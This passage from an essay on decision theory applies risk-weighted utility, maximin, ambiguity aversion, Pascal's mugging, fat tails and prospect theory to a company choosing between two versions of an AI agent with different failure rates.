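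The same function reverses the choice between the two versions of the agent. Taking money as utility and allowing at most one severe failure a year, the scores in millions of dollars are:

- Version A: −515 + 0.99² × 1,000 ≈ 465
- Version B: −525 + 0.999² × 1,000 ≈ 473

A led by 1 million dollars in expected value but now trails by 8 million. The break-even cost of a severe failure falls from 1.11 billion dollars to about 560 million.

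The break-even cost halves because squaring the probability of avoiding a rare disaster roughly doubles the disaster's weight. A 1 percent risk is weighted as 1.99 percent (1 − 0.99²), and a 0.1 percent risk as 0.2 percent (1 − 0.999²). Squaring would have a similar effect on the extinction risks in the previous section, lowering Jones's cut-off from 35 to about 19 percent for nearly logarithmic utility and from 4.9 to about 2.5 percent for γ = 2. These are large changes to a policy, but the uncertainty about the probabilities is larger, so a dispute about the failure rate will often matter more than one about risk attitude.

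Raising p to a higher power would give disasters more weight, but it would also make ordinary bets less attractive. Someone with r(p) = p² refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299, a refusal Thoma and Weisberg call extreme. With r(p) = p³, the winnings would have to reach about $700 for the person to accept. A function that drops steeply just below certainty would give rare disasters extra weight without making coin flips so unattractive. Buchak's theory permits such a function but gives no reason to adopt it.

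Buchak distinguishes coherent risk attitudes from reasonable ones. A person who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be coherent, but most of us would say they give the worst case too much weight. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) admits that there is no precise line between reasonable and unreasonable attitudes. A developer or regulator who uses her theory therefore has to choose a risk function and defend it.

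Rank-dependence doesn't fully escape Rabin's problem either. With r(p) = p² and utility linear in money, Samuelson's colleague can turn down the small bet and still accept an even chance of losing 200 dollars or winning 20,000. But Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments like Rabin's apply to alternatives to expected utility theory in general.

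### One gamble or many

Samuelson's colleague added that he would gladly accept a hundred of the bets together. The hundred bets have an expected profit of 5,000 dollars and less than half a percent chance of an overall loss. Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximiser who refuses the single bet at every relevant level of wealth must also refuse the series. Under Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², one bet scores −25 dollars and a hundred together score more than 4,000, so both of the colleague's answers look rational.

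Thoma turns this apparent success into an objection. People take hundreds of small risks in a lifetime, but rarely all at once. Suppose the colleague may take the bet once a day for a hundred days. On the last day he faces a single bet and refuses it. The day before, he knows he will refuse the last bet, so he is again deciding on a single bet and refuses that too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day. He therefore refuses all hundred bets, although at the outset he would have paid thousands of dollars to commit himself to accepting them.

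He can avoid this by being resolute, that is, by choosing the best overall plan and sticking to it. A resolute person accepts every bet, as someone maximising expected value would. Buchak proved that as independent repetitions of a gamble increase, its average risk-weighted value approaches its expected utility. In Thoma's view, the theory either gives inconsistent advice from one time frame to another or gives nearly the same advice as expected utility theory, which it was meant to replace.

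The problem would arise in AI safety reviews too. Suppose a severe failure costs 600 million dollars instead of a billion. Version A's expected value is then 4.6 million dollars a year higher than version B's. A company that uses r(p) = p² and looks one year ahead scores A at about 473.1 million and B at about 473.8 million, so it chooses B every year. If it scores 16 years as one plan, A comes out narrowly ahead. Only the length of the review period differs between the two calculations.

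At the original cost of a billion dollars, the plan would need to cover about 1,500 years before A overtook B. Even that figure depends on failures being independent and on the company surviving each one to collect income in later years. Pooling works because good results offset bad ones, so it can't help a company that the first severe failure bankrupts, or a species that it wipes out. Pooling also fails if every copy of a model shares a hidden defect.

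Wilkinson proves in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that, for most pairs of options with unequal expected values, a long enough series of other risky decisions brings risk-averse theories into line with expected value. He also proves that, however long the series, these theories still favor the cautious option when the stakes are high enough. His main example compares a charity that certainly cures one person of blindness with one that has a 1 percent chance of curing 101. If utility is the square root of the number cured, the riskier charity becomes the better choice only after more than 2,540 repetitions. Few leaders will make that many decisions about whether to release a system that might cause a pandemic. Wilkinson adds that agreement on everyday choices is a poor reason to treat two theories as equivalent when they disagree about the most important ones.

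Thoma and Weisberg raise a different objection, which does not depend on repeated gambles. Even a person with a sure million dollars may fall ill or lose the money, so no outcome is really certain. They add a bell curve of background uncertainty to each Allais outcome, with a standard deviation equal to a fifth of the value of a million dollars. With r(p) = p², the risky option then ranks higher in both choices, as it does under expected utility theory. They could recover the common pattern of choices only by assuming very little background uncertainty or a narrow range of strongly cautious risk functions.

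This is a good objection to giving extra weight to moderate losses. A national economy fluctuates by far more than a billion dollars a year, so a government that counted all its other risks would value version A's accidents at close to their expected cost. A disaster that killed a tenth of the population would be far outside those fluctuations. If extra weight is ever rational, the case for it is strongest for disasters that are large even compared with everything else that might go wrong.

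### Deciding for other people

A developer who releases a model takes risks on behalf of the public, which never chose the developer's risk function. According to Mogensen (2024), Buchak has argued that people who decide for others should be highly risk-avoidant by default, especially when the largest effects fall on future generations. Reasonable people differ in how much risk they would accept, so someone who doesn't know the attitudes of those affected should avoid imposing a gamble that many of them could reasonably refuse. On this view, a founder may bet his own fortune at even odds, but he should use a more cautious risk function when his decisions put other people's lives at risk.

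Buchak also applies her theory to the fair distribution of well-being. Like the economist John Harsanyi, she asks what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, where each has an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in the society. Each distribution of well-being is then a gamble over whose life one will lead. If one person in a hundred would be ruined, each chooser faces a 1 percent chance of ruin. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes of a gamble will therefore give extra weight to the interests of the worst off.

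Philosophers disagree about whether caution about one's own risks justifies the same caution in public policy. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) argues that Lara Buchak's method can recommend choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational individuals, and choices that guarantee worse distributions. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) points out that her defence depends on a version of Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption, whereas John Rawls, who made the veil famous, wanted people behind it to do without such probabilities.

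Caution has more awkward implications when extinction is one of the outcomes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, observes that work to prevent extinction raises the chance of a long happy future but also, even if by less, the chance of a long miserable one. *Choosing a future for humanity* puts this in terms of three possible futures: painless extinction within a generation, a trillion happy lives, or a trillion miserable ones.

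Suppose that extinction has a utility of 0, the happy future 100 and the miserable one −100, and that survival brings a 70 percent chance of the happy future and a 30 percent chance of the miserable one. The expected utility of survival is 40. With r(p) = p², its score is −100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2, which is worse than extinction. If the chance of the happy future were 75 percent, the score would be 12.5, which is better than extinction. The result depends on guesses about the far future that nobody can check, but it doesn't require an unusual risk function, because r(p) = p² is the same one that ranked version B higher.

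In *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, Pettigrew argues that morality requires a risk-averse rule. He expects many readers to conclude that the ethical premises must be wrong, and says he is agnostic himself. His argument also poses a problem for people who use risk aversion to justify slowing AI down. Risk aversion supports their case if extinction is the worst possible outcome, but can weaken it once they accept that something could be worse.

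### Maximin

The most cautious rule is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best. It is the limiting case of Buchak's theory in which a benefit gets no weight unless it is certain.

Maximin can give strange advice because it ignores probability. If a severe failure can happen at most once a year, A loses 515 million dollars in its worst year and B loses 525 million, so maximin ranks A above B even though A fails ten times as often. It ranks deploying neither version above both, because the worst case is then zero. Applied consistently, maximin would forbid almost any useful activity that might kill someone.

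Defenders of maximin therefore limit it to special conditions. In a 2006 paper on the precautionary principle, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner took three conditions from Rawls: decision-makers have little reliable information about probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and the other options have possible outcomes they cannot accept. He also required the threat to be realistic. Hopster reports that all scholars working on the principle seem to agree on this requirement, since without it any imagined threat could rule out any policy. *There is no core to precaution* replies that no single rule captures precaution, and that the varied practices of navigators fit people's intuitions better.

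For advanced AI, much of the disagreement will be about how much the gains matter. Someone who thinks life without superintelligence is good enough can accept Gardiner's argument, but Bostrom cannot, because he counts 1,400 years of life among the possible gains.

In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he describes four conditions in which it is attractive. Officials might sensibly eliminate a worst case that is very bad and fairly likely, or one that is very unlikely but so bad that its expected harm is still large. They might also do so when extreme outcomes are more probable than moderately bad ones, or when nobody can assign probabilities.

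Under the first three conditions, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would often recommend the same choice as maximin, so they give little support to maximin as a separate rule. The fourth departs from expected utility, but its basis is ignorance of the probabilities (ambiguity aversion), not an attitude to known risks (risk avoidance). *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates these two grounds for pessimism. A safety case that appeals to the worst case should state which ground it relies on, because better evidence about the failure rate would remove ambiguity aversion as a ground but not risk avoidance.

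### Fair risks and large disasters

A regulator who gives disasters extra weight may also have to give up something else that people value. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that a preference for spreading risk evenly conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. Two people are enough to show why. Suppose a regulator has to choose among three policies, and each person's death is independent of the other's:

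| | Risk to each person | Expected deaths | Chance that both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 100% and 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Policy 2 | 50% and 50% | 1 | 25% |
| Policy 3 | 80% and 10% | 0.9 | 8% |

Policy 2 is the fairest, policy 3 minimises expected deaths, and policy 1 is the only one that rules out both people dying. Sharing the risk equally makes it more likely that both survive, but also that both die. A regulator who prefers policy 2 to policy 1 accepts a more variable death toll for the sake of fairness, which is what Keeney means when he says that equity requires a risk-prone utility function over deaths. With r(p) = p², the risk-weighted scores are −1 for policy 1, about −1.38 for policy 2 and −1.12 for policy 3, so giving the worst outcome extra weight favours policy 1, under which one known person is certain to die.

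When the victim is not known in advance, many people tend to give the worst outcomes extra weight. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* compares the certain loss of one unidentified life among N people with an independent 1-in-N risk of death for each. With 100 people, the independent risks leave a 37 percent chance that nobody dies and a 26 percent chance that two or more do. A majority of the people studied were averse to catastrophe and did not favour the more equal spread, at least in the kind of choices the researchers offered.

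An AI disaster that threatened everyone equally would be perfectly fair in Keeney's sense, because each person would face the same chance of death. A regulator who objects to it more strongly than to scattered accidents with the same expected number of deaths must therefore object to its size, and be willing to accept some additional deaths in scattered accidents to prevent it.

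## What should be done when the probability is tiny or unknown?

In the example of versions A and B, the yearly chance of disaster was small but usable, at 1 percent for A and 0.1 percent for B. People also worry about disasters that are far less likely, perhaps one in a trillion, but so large that they could outweigh everything else in the calculation. For other disasters, nobody can defend any figure. People often confuse the two by calling a probability tiny when they only mean that they can't estimate it. A ticket in a fair lottery with a billion tickets has a tiny chance of winning, but we know exactly what it is. The chance that a new kind of AI model would deceive its developers is unknown, and might be 1 percent or 60 percent.

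### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun, so he asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal refuses because he gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning ten times the money, but a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times as much. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise he made, however large. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10^16). After hearing this, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra days of happy life for the wallet, which is worth one happy day. The expected gain is 10^18 / 10^16 − 1, or 99 days, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

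Pascal's first response was a good defence, because if the probability he assigns always falls faster than the promise grows, no promise is large enough to persuade him. The mugger gets around this by making him fix the probability before hearing the prize. The defence is also weaker when the size of the stakes doesn't depend on the mugger's word. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, for example, Balfour constructs a mugging from research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

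Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. He was thinking about an AI that would calculate such tiny probabilities instead of dismissing them. Unless they cancelled out exactly, the small differences between them would determine everything the AI did.

The same thing could happen in a safety review. Suppose a reviewer counts 10^16 future lives at 10 million dollars each, so that extinction costs 10^23 dollars. A critic claims that version A raises the chance of extinction by one in 10^15. Nobody can check that claim, but it implies an expected cost of 100 million dollars, ten times A's extra yearly income. A supporter of A can reply that its medical research lowers the chance of extinction by two in 10^15, and the decision then depends on which invented number is larger.

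### Ignoring small probabilities

One response is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. The French naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000 in 1777. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, he noticed that a healthy man of 56 gives no thought to dying within the next 24 hours, although mortality tables put the chance at about one in 10,190. But people's habits don't prove what is rational. Over a year, the same man's chance of dying is about 3.5 percent, and he would be unwise to ignore that when deciding whether to write a will.

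Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people who maximise expected utility will sometimes end up, with high probability, needlessly poor and near death, and that they should therefore treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Part of his argument is that maximising expected value does well only over a long series of gambles, and a person's one life is too short for that. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts that this has some force for choices about one's own life, but replies that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, and over enough of them even the long shots succeed. At Pascal's odds of about 1 in 10 quadrillion, if all 8 billion people took one such bet every day, one of them would win about every 3,400 years. Wilkinson adds that the universe plausibly contains infinitely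 many decision-makers, but this is little help to a regulator responsible for one planet.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith offers a more practical argument. Everyone agrees that we can ignore outcomes with zero probability, and no one can calculate with infinite precision, so it must also be acceptable to ignore outcomes whose probability is within some margin ε of zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would need its own margin by the same reasoning, so we could ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. Smith also lets ε vary from one gamble to another, so it could always be smaller than the mugger's one in 10^16. And he argues only that people may ignore small probabilities, not that they must, so on his view it isn't irrational for Pascal to pay.

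### How a large risk becomes many negligible ones

Whether a risk falls below a cut-off also depends on how one divides it up. Version A's chance of a severe failure is about one in 36,500 per day, which Buffon would ignore, but about one in 5,200 per week, which he would not. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) gives this dependence on how one partitions the possibilities as the first objection to ignoring improbable ones.

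The problem is serious if regulators judge each model release separately. Suppose they ignore any release with less than a one in 10,000 chance of severe failure, and developers together make 2,000 releases a year, each with a chance of one in 20,000. Every release passes, yet the chance of at least one severe failure that year is about 9.5 percent. A developer whose release is just over the limit could also get under it by splitting the release into several smaller ones.

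Regulators could apply the cut-off to the total risk from all releases over a stated period. A release that adds a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would then use up part of the total risk allowed, so regulators could no longer ignore it.

A safety case can also divide risk by scenario. If it lists 1,000 separate ways a model might cause a catastrophe, each with a chance of one in 20,000, the total risk is about 5 percent. But a reviewer who dismisses every scenario below the cut-off will find no risk.

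*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a version of the rule, called tail discounting, that avoids this problem. It ranks all the outcomes from worst to best and uses the extreme ends only to break ties. The cut-off applies to the combined probability of the outcomes at each end, so listing scenarios separately makes no difference. However, the rule discards the outcomes that conditional value at risk is meant to measure. It also gives strange results near the cut-off. With a cut-off of one in 10,000, a design with a 0.99 in 10,000 chance of killing a billion people ranks above one with a 1.01 in 10,000 chance of killing a single person. An engineer could therefore improve a system's ranking by making its accidents slightly rarer and enormously worse. Beckstead and Thomas don't think this view is tenable, and most regulators won't either.

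Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring probabilities below a cut-off leads either to verdicts as extreme as those it was supposed to prevent or to circular preferences. Letting the cut-off vary with the context doesn't solve the problem.

### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty goes well beyond cut-offs. In their example, someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1 percent. But after 50,000 trades, the holder has given up a certain year of life for a ticket worth 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

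Any theory of how to value gambles has one of three awkward results. On a reckless theory, it is worth giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. On a timid theory, there is a point at which no improvement in the prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower probability of winning it. Any other theory must deny transitivity, so that in a series of gambles each is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

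For disasters, a reckless theory accepts many certain deaths to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough catastrophe. At some point, a timid theory will accept any increase in a disaster's size in exchange for a slightly lower probability. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments count especially heavily against timidity about disasters.

The theories in the previous two sections don't avoid this problem. Expected utility theory is timid if utility has a limit and reckless if it doesn't. Buchak's theory is also reckless unless utility has a limit. With r(p) = p², Pascal would give the prize a weight of 10^-32 instead of 10^-16, so the mugger would only have to promise more than 10^32 days. The same function roughly doubles the weight of a small chance of disaster, so a mugger could rob Pascal more easily with threats than with promises.

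Limiting utility also has odd consequences. If wonderful things in remote galaxies had already brought the universe close to the maximum, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would hardly count as an improvement. But recklessness has problems too. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. A reckless theory can rank such a game above every prize the player could win.

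Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, a donor can spend 2,000 dollars on mosquito nets and save one life for certain, or fund research into running minds on an exotic form of matter called positronium. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admits that his own intuition is against the research if the odds are one in 10^100, but he doesn't trust intuition here. Jurors, for example, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. He argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to accept something worse, such as letting the choice between charities depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. He concedes that some readers will find it easier to refuse one of the devil's trades than to accept where the trades lead.

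Few decisions about AI depend on whether tiny probabilities should be ignored. At 10 million dollars a life, the deaths of the 8 billion people now alive would cost 8 × 10^16 dollars. A one in 10 million yearly chance of extinction is then an expected loss of 8 billion dollars a year, which a reviewer can take seriously without appealing to astronomical stakes. A yearly chance below about one in 8 billion is an expected loss smaller than the 10 million dollars that A earns over B, so it doesn't change the choice between them, even without a probability cut-off. Including 10^16 future lives lowers that threshold to one in 10^16. No one can estimate a risk that precisely, and the chance that the safety argument is wrong will be far larger.

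### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the other has an unknown mix. A player picks an urn and a colour, and wins 100 dollars by drawing that colour. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer the urn with the known mix.

No single probability can explain preferring the known urn both when betting on red and when betting on black. This preference would mean that the chance of each color in the other urn is less than half, but the two chances have to add up to one. People seem to dislike ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

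Ellsberg's other example has a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second choice only adds yellow to both bets in the first, so switching preference violates the independence axiom. Such cases are one reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) includes imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

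The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied that anyone can remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on. The chance of winning from the unknown urn is then exactly half, whatever the urn contains. This is a good argument against paying much to avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn, but a developer can't toss a coin to cancel out an unknown failure rate.

### Using a range of failure rates

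Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such cases in 1989, called maxmin expected utility. Instead of one probability distribution, the decision-maker has a set C of distributions that the evidence doesn't rule out. Each option gets the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it:

value of an option = min over P in C of (P(x_1) × u(x_1) + P(x_2) × u(x_2) + …)

The best option has the highest such value. If the unknown urn contains between 30 and 70 red balls, a bet on either colour is worth 30 dollars under this rule, compared with 50 for the known urn. Under maximin, all these bets would be worth nothing, because each can lose.

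Suppose the developer of versions A and B can estimate each failure rate only to within a factor of ten either way. The table gives expected value in millions of dollars a year, and its third row shows a version B that has had much less testing.

| | Lowest rate | Best estimate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A (10^-10 to 10^-8) | 484 | 475 | 385 |
| Version B (10^-11 to 10^-9) | 474.9 | 474 | 465 |
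| Version B, little tested (10^-11 to 10^-8) | 474.9 | 474 | 375 |

Maxmin uses only the last column. A's lead of 1 million dollars becomes a deficit of 80 million, so the company should choose B. But if B has been tested so little that its rate could also be as high as 10^-8, the company should choose A, even though B's best estimate is ten times lower. The rule gives developers a reason to test, because narrowing the range raises an option's value even when the best estimate stays the same.

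Under maxmin, the company should deploy neither version if it can't rule out a failure rate above about one in 20 million tasks for either.

The rule's main weakness is that someone has to choose the range. If the range includes every logically possible rate, the worst case is that the model fails on every task, and the rule becomes as restrictive as maximin. The rule also gives the top of the range the same full weight whether most experts believe it or only one does.

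Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji dealt with that second problem in 2005 with their smooth model of ambiguity. It gives each possible distribution P_i a weight μ_i for how plausible it is:

value = μ_1 × φ(EU_1) + μ_2 × φ(EU_2) + …

EU_i is the option's expected utility if P_i is correct, and φ is concave, like the utility curve of a risk-averse person. If φ is a straight line, the model reduces to expected utility. The more sharply φ curves, the closer the model comes to maxmin.

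Suppose each version has a 10 in 11 chance of having the lowest rate in its original range and a 1 in 11 chance of having the highest. The average rates then equal the original estimates, so A still leads by 1 million dollars in expected value. With φ(x) = −e^(−x/1,000), where x is in millions of dollars, A's lead shrinks to the equivalent of about 0.6 million. With φ(x) = −e^(−x/100), B leads by about 4 million. The smooth model keeps a single pessimist from deciding the result, but it requires weights and a curve, and people can disagree about either.

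### When the average has no limit

Severity may be as uncertain as probability. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem and applied it to climate change. According to the theorem, under certain conditions the expected value of having a little more to consume in a possible catastrophe is infinite. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost everything it has today to be slightly better off in the worst futures.

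Suppose damage x cuts consumption to e^(−x) of its normal level. With the utility functions that Jones used, an extra unit of consumption is then worth e^(γx) times as much as usual. If f(x) is the probability density of damage x, the average of this factor is

∫ e^(γx) × f(x) dx

With γ = 2, each further tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable. The average value of an extra unit is finite only if each such fall is more than 100 times less likely than the one before. This is eventually true under a bell curve, but not far out in a fat tail, where probability falls more slowly than any exponential. Weitzman expects fat tails because nobody knows how wide the bell curve is. Averaging over all the widths that fit a limited set of data produces a fat tail, even if the true distribution has a thin one.

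William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem applies only in limited circumstances. It requires a fat enough tail, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Any floor under consumption removes the infinity. Weitzman accepted this, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on the level of the floor, which can't be determined from the data.

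The cost of an AI accident could raise the same problem, and the choice between versions A and B could then depend on a maximum loss that no one has observed. Suppose a severe failure costs at least 100 million dollars, and the chance that it costs more than a given amount halves each time that amount doubles. Half of all severe failures then cost more than 200 million dollars and a tenth cost more than 1 billion, but the average cost is infinite. If losses can't exceed 1 trillion dollars, the average is about 1.02 billion, just below the break-even cost of 1.11 billion, so version A has the higher expected value. If losses can reach 100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, the average is about 1.48 billion and version B is better.

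When extreme outcomes are possible in both directions, the expected value may be undefined rather than infinite. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that, given our evidence, this is plausibly true of the value of humanity's future. Someone who relied on expected value alone could then never rank one real-world option above another.

### Whether to give a number at all

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to NDTV, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A few days later, CNN's Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, what percentage chance he gave that outcome.

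The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong* reports that Amodei didn't give an overall probability of something going wrong. He said he used to talk about such probabilities, but that "a 10% chance" sounds like a roll of the dice. He now finds it more illuminating to ask which paths lead to good outcomes and which to bad ones. He said the chance of something going wrong is very low on the right paths and could be higher than 10% on the wrong ones. He also thinks going too slowly would be very dangerous, because the wrong people would end up in charge of the technology.

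A single figure for the chance of disaster leaves out how much the risk depends on the path the industry takes. Suppose the industry is equally likely to take the right path or the wrong one, and the chance of disaster is 1 percent on the right path and 19 percent on the wrong one. The overall chance is 10 percent. It would also be 10 percent if each path carried a 10 percent chance of disaster, but then there would be no point in trying to get the industry to change course.

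People also have good reason to be wary of figures with no data behind them, like the extinction risks in Jones's models. But describing the paths doesn't remove the need for numbers. One company can't choose the path for the whole industry, so it has to consider how likely the industry is to take the wrong one. "Very low" could mean 1 percent or 3 percent, which fall on either side of Jones's cut-off of 1.9 percent for γ = 3. Words also hide disagreement. In the 1950s the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by "a serious possibility" in a report they had all approved, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. If each developer reports only that the risk from its own release is very low, nobody can add up the risks of 2,000 releases or check afterwards whose estimates were good.

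A decision-maker can sometimes manage without a best estimate by working out what probability would change the decision. A company choosing between version A and no deployment only needs to know whether the failure rate is above or below about one in 20 million tasks, and a rough range may be enough to tell. A rough range would not help it choose between A and B by expected value, because the two values are nearly equal.

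## How do people value small chances of extreme outcomes?

A company that knows its failure rates still has to decide how much weight to give a 1 percent chance of disaster. Under Buchak's theory, the decision-maker chooses that weight, and when the risk falls on the public, it seems natural to ask the public. Researchers have spent decades asking people about small chances of large losses. The answers follow some regular patterns, but they also change with how people learn the odds and how the question describes the outcomes.

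### Asking for preferences

Most experiments ask people to choose between gambles, such as a certain loss of 5 dollars and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000 dollars. Both options lose 5 dollars on average, so someone who prefers the certain loss is not choosing by expected value alone. Researchers vary the certain loss until the person has no preference between the two. The certain loss at that point is called the gamble's certainty equivalent.

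A second method is to ask people what they would pay for safety, and their answers are one source of estimates of the value of a statistical life. Someone who values small risks consistently should pay about ten times as much for ten times the reduction in risk. James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys of this kind in 1999 and found that stated payments usually rose by much less, so the answers are less precise than they look. Some published figures for willingness to pay come from economic models instead of surveys. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes an imaginary planner who would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid an extinction risk that looks almost negligible, a result that follows from the utility function the economists chose.

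To study how people value preventing disasters, researchers often ask them to choose between public safety programmes. One programme might prevent a single accident that would kill 100 people, and another might prevent 100 accidents that would kill one person each. Respondents choose for other people, as a regulator does, and don't have to imagine paying for anything.

Asking experts how likely a catastrophe is doesn't show how much risk they would accept. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that its researchers and MIT FutureTech surveyed 272 AI experts, who judged the probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next five years to be at least 10 percent. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. They rated the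 probability and severity of 24 risks. An expert who estimates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe might think that even 0.1 percent is too much.

In public debate, it is easy to confuse how likely people think a disaster is with how much risk they would accept. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that a 10 percent "p(doom)", meaning someone's probability that AI ends in disaster, is sometimes shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty. It adds that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. That is probably true, but it is a claim about preferences, so a survey of probabilities cannot establish it.

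One also cannot infer people's priorities from their beliefs. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026, in which 27 percent said that human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. The title's claim that voters don't care goes beyond these results. A voter can think extinction likely and still put the cost of living first, perhaps because they think politicians can do nothing about AI, or because calling something "likely" in a poll commits them to very little.

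### The weighting curve

In *Prospect theory*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) proposed the best-known theory of how people choose between gambles. In their theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, not as levels of wealth, and multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. These weights are usually lower than the probabilities, but low probabilities are overweighted, which may help to explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. That combination is hard to explain with a single curved utility function.

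Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised the theory and measured the weights. They recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions and paid them a flat $25 each. A computer showed the students one gamble at a time, such as a 25 percent chance of winning $150 and a 75 percent chance of winning $50, along with its expected value. The student compared the gamble with seven sure amounts, then with seven more that were spaced more closely around the point where their preference had switched. Tversky and Kahneman took the midpoint between the highest sure amount rejected and the lowest accepted as the gamble's certainty equivalent.

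The students' attitude to risk depended on whether they faced a gain or a loss and on how likely it was. When the chance of a loss was 10 percent or less, 80 percent of their choices were risk averse. When it was 50 percent or more, 87 percent of their choices were risk seeking, as they preferred to gamble on escaping the loss altogether. For gains the pattern reversed, and the students mostly took risks when the chance of winning was small and avoided them when it was large. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

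To describe these choices, Tversky and Kahneman fitted a weighting function. For losses it is

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

where p is the stated probability and δ controls how far the curve departs from a straight line. If δ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median student had a δ of 0.69. For gains the same formula fitted best with 0.61, which bends the curve slightly more. They also estimated that an amount x, gained or lost, counts as x^0.88, and that losses count 2.25 times as much as equal gains.

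| Stated probability | Weight if it is a loss | Weight if it is a gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 42% |
| 10% | 17% | 19% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| One in a million | 0.007% | 0.022% |

The students chose as if a 1 percent chance of loss were four times as large, even though they could read the exact probability on the screen. The weights are therefore not mistaken beliefs about the probability.

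The weights for losses clearly favour version B of the agent. If a company takes its ordinary income as the starting point, values money in proportion to its amount, and changes only the weights, it treats version A's yearly 1 percent chance of losing a billion dollars as a cost of about 40 million, and version B's 0.1 percent chance as a cost of about 8 million. B is then worth roughly 21 million dollars a year more than A. The break-even cost of a severe failure is about 320 million, compared with 1.11 billion under expected value and 560 million under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p².

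The curve also values eliminating a risk more than an equal reduction that leaves some risk. With the 1992 weights, cutting the chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent lowers its decision weight by 2.3 percentage points, while cutting it from 1 percent to zero lowers the weight by 4. Expected utility treats the two cuts as equal. But people respond too little to large proportional reductions. Version B's risk is a tenth of A's, but its weight is about a fifth of A's.

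### Outside the tested range

The 4 percent figure is less reliable than it sounds. The median student would have accepted a certain loss of 14 dollars to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 400, which is 3.5 times the expected loss. The same student would have accepted a certain loss of only 3 dollars to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 200, which is 1.5 times the expected loss. The fitted formula predicts about 10 dollars for the first gamble and 5 for the second. Individual answers were also noisy. When students faced the same gamble in a different session, the average correlation between their two answers was only 0.55.

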